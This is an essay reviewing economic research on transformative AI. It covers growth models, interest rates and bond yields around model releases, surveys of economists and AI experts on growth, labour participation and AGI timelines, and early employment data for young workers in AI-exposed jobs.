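Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different result for wages by separating the work that growth can't continue without (bottleneck work) from the rest (supplementary work). He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing power becomes more plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may permanently leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

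Restrepo suggests, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that a large share of the jobs people do now may not be essential to growth, and that firms may never bother to automate them. He expects the economy to use its computing power instead on problems such as reducing existential risks. A restaurant, for example, might keep its waiters because the chips that could replace them can be used more profitably elsewhere.

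Pay in this economy depends on the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that computing power could earn $40,000 a year in its best alternative use, no firm would pay a person much more than $40,000. Wages need not collapse as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but the labour share still approaches zero. If a worker earns $60,000 in an economy that produces $100,000 per worker, the labour share is 60%. If output per worker then rises to $10 million and the wage stays the same, the share falls to 0.6%, although the worker can buy as much as before.

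Output in the model is the sum of what computing power produces and what people produce. If everyone stopped working, output in a large economy would barely fall, which gives the paper its title. A government that taxed wages to support people without work would therefore be relying on a vanishing share of the economy, whether or not wages had fallen.

### How far the models answer the bottleneck argument

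Korinek and Suh accept that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and they use the same elasticity of substitution, one half, as Jones does in his account of weak links. With enough capital, output can then quadruple each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, that share halves about every 70 years and output grows by 2% a year. At 10% a year, the share halves about every seven years, and output could grow by 20% a year if investment kept up. Growth in the model can therefore be slow or explosive, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

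But most of these models assume the speed of automation, so they show what would follow from full automation within 20 years but aren't evidence that it is likely. Korinek and Suh's range of five to 20 years comes from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, and his earlier prediction about radiologists was badly wrong.

Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, tries to derive the speed instead. GATE is a computer model of the whole economy that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. It has three connected parts:

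1. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases effective computing power, a measure that combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software.
2. Computing power used to train AI widens the range of tasks it can do, and computing power used to run it increases the number of digital workers on each task.
3. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

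The model also includes delays in building factories and data centres, and limits on energy and hardware efficiency. It still projects growth of roughly 30% a year by 2035, according to Cunningham's comparison of forecasts.

Epoch AI describes GATE as an early attempt and lists many weaknesses. The model ignores the supply of training data, treats progress in algorithms as a single number, and automates a fixed list of tasks by a simple rule, without separating manual from mental work. It also assumes that a benevolent planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest. Real investors don't know whether the next generation of chips will pay off, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. However, GATE also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which lowers its growth estimates. On balance, the 30% figure looks more like what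 would be possible if nobody hesitated to invest than a central forecast.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified. It reviews nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive.

The models give good reason to doubt that a few slow tasks must always limit growth, since machines could eventually do those tasks too. They are much less informative about adoption lags. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, firms use machines for a task as soon as machines can do it and enough capital is available. Korinek also assumes that capable robots arrive soon after AGI, while acknowledging that they will probably take longer than five years. If hospitals and building firms took decades to reorganise,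 growth could stay modest long after machines became capable of producing explosive growth.

### What interest rates imply

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors think of all this. They published the argument online and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

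r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and g is the growth they expect in their consumption. The term γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

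With a discount rate of 1% and a gamma of 1, the real interest rate is 3% if people expect growth of 2%, and 11% if they expect growth of 10%. With a gamma of 2, the rates are 5% and 21%. A thirty-year bond's yield reflects average growth over the bond's life, so with a gamma of 1 it would be about 8% if everyone expected a transformation in ten years.

A risk of extinction also raises interest rates. Savings are worthless to people who won't be alive to spend them, so the yearly chance of extinction adds to the discount rate. A 1% chance each year raises the interest rate by one percentage point. Investors who believed that AI would arrive soon should therefore demand higher rates, whether they expected it to bring wealth or extinction.

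Rates of 8% or more on thirty-year loans would be easy to notice. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have not reached 8% since. The yield on thirty-year inflation-indexed Treasury bonds stayed below 3% throughout 2025, and in March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026). Halperin also worked on the six-year simulation of explosive growth. The two positions are compatible because the simulation describes what automated research would do, while bond prices reflect whether investors expect it.

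Low rates are much better evidence against a near-certain transformation than against a possible one. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 10% in ten years and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. With a discount rate of 1% and a gamma of 1, the thirty-year yield is about 3.6%, compared with 3% if they see no chance of a jump. The yield is 4.7% if the chance is 50%, and 7.2% if it is 90%. A small chance has little effect because investors value the bond mainly for the future in which they stay relatively poor and need the money. A 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add only about 0.7 percentage points.

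Differences of that size are hard to separate from other influences on bond prices, such as government deficits. The formula also predicts the level of rates poorly. With a gamma of 2, a common choice, it gives a real rate of 5% at ordinary growth, well above what bonds pay. Economists can learn more from how rates change when expectations change. In the latest version of their paper, Chow and colleagues find that countries with higher growth, and higher expected growth, tend to have higher real rates over the medium term. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

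### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such changes around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If a strong new model leads investors to expect faster growth or greater danger, yields should rise according to the formula.

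Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds. The decline tended to start before the release and lasted for about six weeks afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates in the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, chance alone would produce declines this unusual about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release. For a window of 30 days the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out coincidence.

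The pattern is clearer when they separate good news about AI progress from bad. They checked whether the predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 release dates and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, and chance alone would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The decline doesn't depend on any single release, and for longer-term bonds it remains after they control for economic surprises and the general tone of the news.

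Taken at face value, the standard formula implies that each release lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or that it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by almost 1.5 points, most of the 2% at which American incomes normally grow each year. It is hard to believe that better AI made investors so much more pessimistic about growth.

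The result itself also calls for caution. Thirty declines of a tenth of a percentage point would total three points, yet long-term Treasury yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either the declines faded or other news more than offset them. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the windows around them overlap heavily. The study gives fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it does not establish what they think AI will do.

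### Who sets prices, and how far ahead they look

One explanation for falling yields is that the people who buy safe bonds will not profit from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI makes the owners of risky assets much richer, while the households that set the price of safe bonds do not share in the gains. Those households want to save more, so the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

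A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households race to build up wealth, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who will own it, which nobody can yet observe. This weakens the original argument considerably, since it relied on rates rising in every case.

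Other economists explain the decline in yields without assuming that any group loses out. Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains from an AI boom go mostly to rich households, which save much of the money and so push interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which did not change consistently around the releases. None of these explanations easily accounts for why yields did not rise on bad news about AI.

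Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This fits the idea that ownership matters, because free models spread the gains beyond the shareholders of a few companies. It could also reflect differences between a small number of events.

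Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a separate objection, that economic growth can take different forms. The formula treats a richer future as one with more of the same goods, in which an extra dollar matters less. If AI led to new goods, such as a treatment that slowed ageing, people might want to save for them, and interest rates could stay flat or fall.

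Markets may also be wrong. The usual reply is that anyone who knew better could profit from the mistake, for example by borrowing at today's low fixed rates or betting against long-term bonds. The bet would pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds, even if AGI had not yet arrived. But that could take many years, during which the position costs money to hold and clients may withdraw their funds. A bet on extinction is even harder to profit from, since the trader gains only if other investors become frightened early enough to leave time to spend the profits. Pension funds and central banks buy long-term bonds largely to match their obligations or carry out policy, whatever they think about AI.

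Company spending suggests much higher expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who infer from large technology firms' investment in AI and from industry forecasts that those firms expect rapid GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The firms know more about the technology than most bond investors do, but they also have a stronger interest in believing in it. Even a modest chance of an enormous profit can justify building data centres, while by the earlier calculation a modest chance of rapid growth would barely affect the yield on a thirty-year bond.

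## What surveys show, and whether the dispute is about AI or the economy

Bond prices and data-centre budgets are indirect evidence of what people expect from AI, but researchers have also surveyed economists directly. In the most detailed survey so far, economists expected AI to become far more capable by 2030 but the economy to grow at roughly its usual pace. Their answers bear on a further dispute, over whether economists and AI insiders disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

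### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from industry and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

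Each participant gave an unconditional forecast, meaning their overall view, and conditional forecasts for three scenarios. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it. A capability counts only if an AI system is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
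- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days and nearly all of a company's customer service. Driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can, and robots wash up in any American home as fast as most people.
- In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. Automated researchers compress years of work into months or days, and one system can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the contract for it. Robots can work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while they are there.

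On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They therefore put the chance of at least moderate progress at about 61%, compared with 62% for the AI experts and 55% for superforecasters.

To get these percentages, Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They also told participants that an earlier group of experts had predicted that 29.8% of such a panel would choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' figure for moderate progress is within a percentage point of the 47.9% they were shown, so some of them may have started from it.

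### What economists expect in each case

The table gives the median forecasts of the economists. Growth is the annual average over the five years to the date shown.

| | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 | Labour share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Slow scenario | 2.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% | 52% |
| Moderate scenario | 2.6% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 50% |
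| Rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 45% |

The overall forecast is optimistic, even though it is close to the 2.4% that American growth averaged in the five years before the survey. The population is ageing, and most official and private forecasters expect growth of only about 2% for the rest of the decade. The economists also expected annual TFP growth to rise from 1% to 1.5% by 2050. If AI accounts for most of that increase, the typical economist in the survey expects several times as much from AI as Acemoglu does.

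In the rapid scenario, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The last decade in which the United States grew by 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Growth at that rate is a boom, but it is far below explosive growth of 30%, and even the AI experts' median forecast for 2050 was only 5.3%.

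The forecasts for work depart further from past experience. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Much of the forecast fall to 55% would come from ageing, so Karger and colleagues compare the 55% with the 59.2% that economists expect if progress is slow. The gap of 4.2 points is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists expected unemployment of only 6%, but people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so even a large loss of work might not raise the official rate above 6%.

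The 55% figure is a rough estimate. Young and European economists were more willing to take part than others, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented groups. Without the weights, the median would have been 58%. Individual economists were also very unsure. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that participation would be between 45.5% and 61%, and the same chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%.

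### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% finished the survey. Ninety of those who finished were economists, and 69 of them met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers had hoped to recruit 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two. Weighting can correct for age and region, but not for the missing views of people who declined because they thought the exercise pointless or the answer obvious.

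The survey's design may also have pulled forecasts towards historical trends. A graph of historical data appeared prominently beside the economic questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on it too heavily. Such data are a reasonable starting point when the future resembles the past, but in the rapid scenario it may not.

### What changed during 2026

AI improved quickly after the survey closed in February 2026. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the month the survey began, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, in November 2026, that its new model scored 41.3%.

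That is close to the "half of all freelance jobs" in the slow scenario and well short of the "almost all" in the moderate one, with four years left until 2030. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios refer to software jobs of a stated length and the index also covers other kinds of freelance work. But a rise of almost 39 points in 13 months makes it hard to believe that AI will still be doing only half of a freelancer's day-long jobs in 2030.

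Mathematics has already passed the slow scenario, in which people still make almost all breakthroughs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

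This evidence does not settle which scenario a panel would choose in 2030, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. An AI that can prove theorems but cannot unload a dishwasher, for example, fits none of them. The advances of 2026 are strong evidence against slow progress in mental work but weak evidence about progress in robotics.

Some experts had become more confident of rapid progress even before these results. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regularly surveyed group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two groups contained different people, so the gap may not reflect a change of mind.

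### When experts expect AGI

LEAP has also asked when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system that met this standard in accounting and programming but not in law would not qualify.

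The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The experts' median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median of 2047. News reports of surveys like this often don't mention the assumption. Without it, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%).

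Economists made up less than a quarter of the experts in LEAP's February survey, so these dates do not reflect the views of economists in particular. The dates are close to 2047, which Karger and colleagues cite from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, although those researchers were predicting when AI would outperform people at all tasks, including physical ones.

LEAP's members raised their expectations of AI between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Both times, they rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest given how much AI changed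 in those nine months, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

Their short-term forecasts became outdated faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress expected by the end of the year had arrived in under three weeks. Experts who misjudge eight months by that much may well misjudge 24 years, though this does not justify scaling up their long-range forecasts in proportion.

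### The case that the dispute is about AI

In Cunningham's comparison, most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth, while people in or close to the AI industry expect it to add between 3 and 30. He concludes that the two groups largely agree about economics but disagree about AI, mainly about how fast its capabilities will improve. He sees much less disagreement over AI's current effects, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI's work can replace people's.

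The published forecasts fit this reading well. Acemoglu assumed modest AI, while Korinek and Suh assumed machines that can do everything. Both forecasts used task-based models in which hard-to-replace tasks hold back growth. If either side adopted the other's assumptions about the technology, it might reach many of the other's conclusions.

Comparing published forecasts cannot show what Acemoglu would predict if he were certain that AGI would arrive in 2030. He might still expect firms to take decades to use it. Researchers would have to ask people with different views to assume the same AI capabilities and predict what would follow, as Karger and colleagues did with their scenarios.

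### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. They used a standard method for dividing variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average.

Imagine picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to the probabilities, and finally a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a spread of growth rates. Call the growth rate Y, the economist I and the scenario R. The variance then has four parts:

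Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Here E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The table explains the four parts in the same order and gives each one's share of the total.

| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
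| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Each economist's own uncertainty is by far the largest part. Almost all the remaining disagreement is about outcomes. For growth to 2030, economists typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points because they disagree about outcomes, and by less than 0.1 because they disagree about the scenarios.

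Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress has little effect on growth forecasts. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 7% and the other at 20%, which is roughly the range covered by the middle half of the economists. Their overall forecasts differ by 13% of 1.1 percentage points, or about 0.14 points.

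Now suppose they both put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%, but one expects growth of 3.5% in that scenario and the other expects 8%. This disagreement about effects makes their overall forecasts differ by 14% of 4.5 points, or 0.63 points, which is more than four times the previous gap.

A forecast of 8% is unusual for an economist, though. The middle half of economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario in 2050 runs from 3% to 4.5%, which would produce a gap of 0.21 points. The middle half of AI experts' forecasts runs from 3.1% to 10%, which would produce a gap of nearly one point.

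The result also depends on how much economists think AI would affect growth. If both economists in the example expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, their disagreement over its probability would put their overall forecasts 3.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 6% and 8% in the rapid scenario and give it chances of 10% and 40%. Disagreement about the scenarios then contributes more than three times as much variance as disagreement about outcomes. The method can therefore detect a dispute about AI, but it found little sign of one among these economists because most of them think even extraordinary AI would change growth by only about a point.

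### What the decomposition can't separate

Karger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to beliefs about "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems", but their figures support a weaker claim. Disagreement about growth to 2030 within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, of which 10.5 percentage points come from the slow and moderate scenarios and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Some of that disagreement probably has little to do with AI, since the economists also mentioned trade wars, immigration and ageing when explaining their forecasts.

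The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall view. An economist who is sure of slow progress and another who is sure of moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about AI. Economists disagreed most about the choice between these two scenarios, and the middle half gave the slow scenario a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would raise the share of variance due to disagreement about AI from 0.3% to perhaps 2%, still far below the share due to disagreement about outcomes.

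A more serious problem affects the forecasts for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists could agree on every detail of the rapid scenario while one expects progress to stall in 2031 and the other expects AI to keep improving for twenty years. They would give different growth rates for 2050 because they disagree about AI, but the decomposition would classify the difference as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that barely meets the scenario's description and another may picture AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues recognise this ambiguity but think it had little effect, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar futures.

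### How both conclusions could hold

LEAP's February survey offers another test, because it included computer scientists. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050 if rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 50% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 52% |
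| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 56% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but expected it to affect growth and jobs more. If the professions disagreed only about AI, their forecasts for the same scenario should have been similar. The gap is already two points in the forecasts to 2030, which differing views about AI in the 2040s cannot explain. The panel had only 51 computer scientists and 54 economists, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction supports Karger and colleagues.

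Cunningham could still be right about the people he compared. The widest gaps in his comparison are between economists who write about today's AI and insiders who expect machines to do nearly everything. Such insiders are rare in the surveys. Karger and colleagues sent some 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, counting duplicates, and 27 were in the sample. Those who took part gave moderate answers by the standards of their industry. By comparison, Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could enable sustained growth of 10–20% a year, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026).

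The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Two economists who forecast growth of 2% and 3% probably expect similar AI but disagree about the economy. Acemoglu and Amodei disagree about AI, and probably about the economy too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider divide to economics, specifically economists' belief in bottlenecks. He cites, for example, work by Jones and Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

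*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* instead attributes the uncertainty to poor measurement, arguing that the usual tests of AI are a bad match for the tasks people do at work. High scores therefore convince a computer scientist that AI is ready to transform the economy, while an economist sees no reason to expect an effect on GDP. The paper proposes tests built on the American government's list of occupational tasks. Such tests would help to settle what AI can do at work, but not how long an organisation such as a hospital takes to reorganise, which is much of what the economists in the surveys disagree about.

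This affects how much the progress of 2026 should change anyone's mind. If economists disagreed only about AI, each new model would bring the two sides closer together. Based on the survey's median forecasts, an economist who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and now considers it certain would raise predicted growth for 2050 by about one percentage point. Only evidence about adoption, bottlenecks and jobs could change that forecast much further.

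### Which policies economists support

Karger and colleagues also asked participants whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. Economists preferred help for displaced workers to broader programmes, as the figures for four of the policies show.

| Policy | Support among economists | Support among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% |
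| Unemployment benefit of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The other two were a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI research and infrastructure.

Economists' support for a policy did not depend only on how much they thought it would help employment. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but liked it least. They expected better unemployment benefits to have no effect on growth or participation, but most still supported them, some because the payments would act as a social stabiliser.

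The economists favoured retraining but did not think it would be enough. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected it to raise participation by one percentage point in 2030, less than half of the 2.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios that year. Several economists warned that AI might advance faster than people could retrain.

The public is enthusiastic about guaranteed jobs even though its median prediction for participation in 2050 under rapid progress was about 58%, three points higher than the economists'. Furman (2026) notes in the Wall Street Journal article *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* that polls nonetheless show Americans are more anxious than excited about AI and work. People may want a guarantee because they fear a bad outcome even if they think it unlikely. They may also like guaranteed work regardless of what AI does.

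None of the six policies was a safety measure, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The support for retraining therefore shows which labour policies economists prefer, but not whether they would rather spend the money on preventing a catastrophe.

### What other polls add on jobs

Prominent economists were almost absent from the main survey, but they answer regular polls by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school. In May 2026 the centre asked its American panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. About 40 economists replied. With their answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and less than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

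The panel was more worried about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. Nearly 70% thought that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. Acemoglu was unsure about the effect on skilled workers' earnings. He commented that there was little evidence outside coding, and that skilled people who lost their jobs might take work from the less skilled.

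Economists making near-term forecasts expect little change in total employment. On a mid-2026 panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, 52% thought AI would be at least a mild drag on American employment over the following year, and 35% expected a net gain. On average, the panel forecast that unemployment would rise from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. Even if AI caused all of that increase, it would be too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation.

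Asking about unemployment may also miss the harm that economists expect. Erik Hurst of Chicago told the Clark Center that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labour-force participation rather than raised unemployment, and James Stock of Harvard thought AI was also more likely to reduce participation. Kenneth Judd of Stanford expected many workers to lose pay and some older ones to retire early. An economist can therefore doubt that AI will raise unemployment and still expect it to put millions of people out of work. The median economist predicted roughly this for the rapid scenario.

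## What the employment data show so far

Researchers have tested Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast more than any other about AI and jobs. He warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, and told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. As Transformer points out, American unemployment has stayed above 10% for a long period only once, during the Great Depression. Amodei's range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and the unemployment rate in June 2026 was 4.2%. For it to reach 10%, the low end of his forecast, by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work.

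Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes how Amodei's position has since changed. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% full time and become about ten times as productive. By June he was again warning that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

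Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace millions of people from their current jobs but to raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank raised its displacement estimate from 6–7% to about 9% of American workers over a decade, or roughly 15 million people.

Most people who lose a job find another, so AI can displace many workers over time while adding little to unemployment at any one time. If 0.9% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take six months to find new ones, about 0.45% of the workforce will be unemployed because of AI at any time. If a decade of these losses came within two years, perhaps because a recession pushed firms to cut costs, the figure would be about 2.3%. For AI to raise unemployment from 4.2% to 10%, nearly 12% of workers would have to lose their jobs to it every year,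 assuming they still took six months to find new ones.

Longer job searches would also raise unemployment, and Goldman Sachs has found some evidence of them. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* describes the bank's study of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey it used has no questions about AI, so Goldman's economists built an index from each occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. They classed the top 30% as probably displaced by AI.

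From 2025 on, people in that group searched for work about a month longer than others who had lost jobs, and they were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Before 2023 there was no significant difference, so people who lost these jobs have not always had unusual trouble finding new ones. But a slump in hiring for office work would produce the same pattern, whatever caused it.

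### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu also started from, and tracks employment in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

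Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. That leaves 89 young workers in exposed jobs for every 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, became famous for a figure of 13%, and a later version gave 16%. Both came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four points in a year. Comparing the latest simpler figure with the adjusted 13% would wrongly suggest a six-point increase.

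A gap of this size barely shows up in national unemployment figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to at most 1.2% of employment in the sample, and many of the people who might have held them found other work. The method also slightly overstates the loss, because a graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the jobs used for comparison.

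Firms have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, much like everyone else. An 11% fall in three and a half years is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

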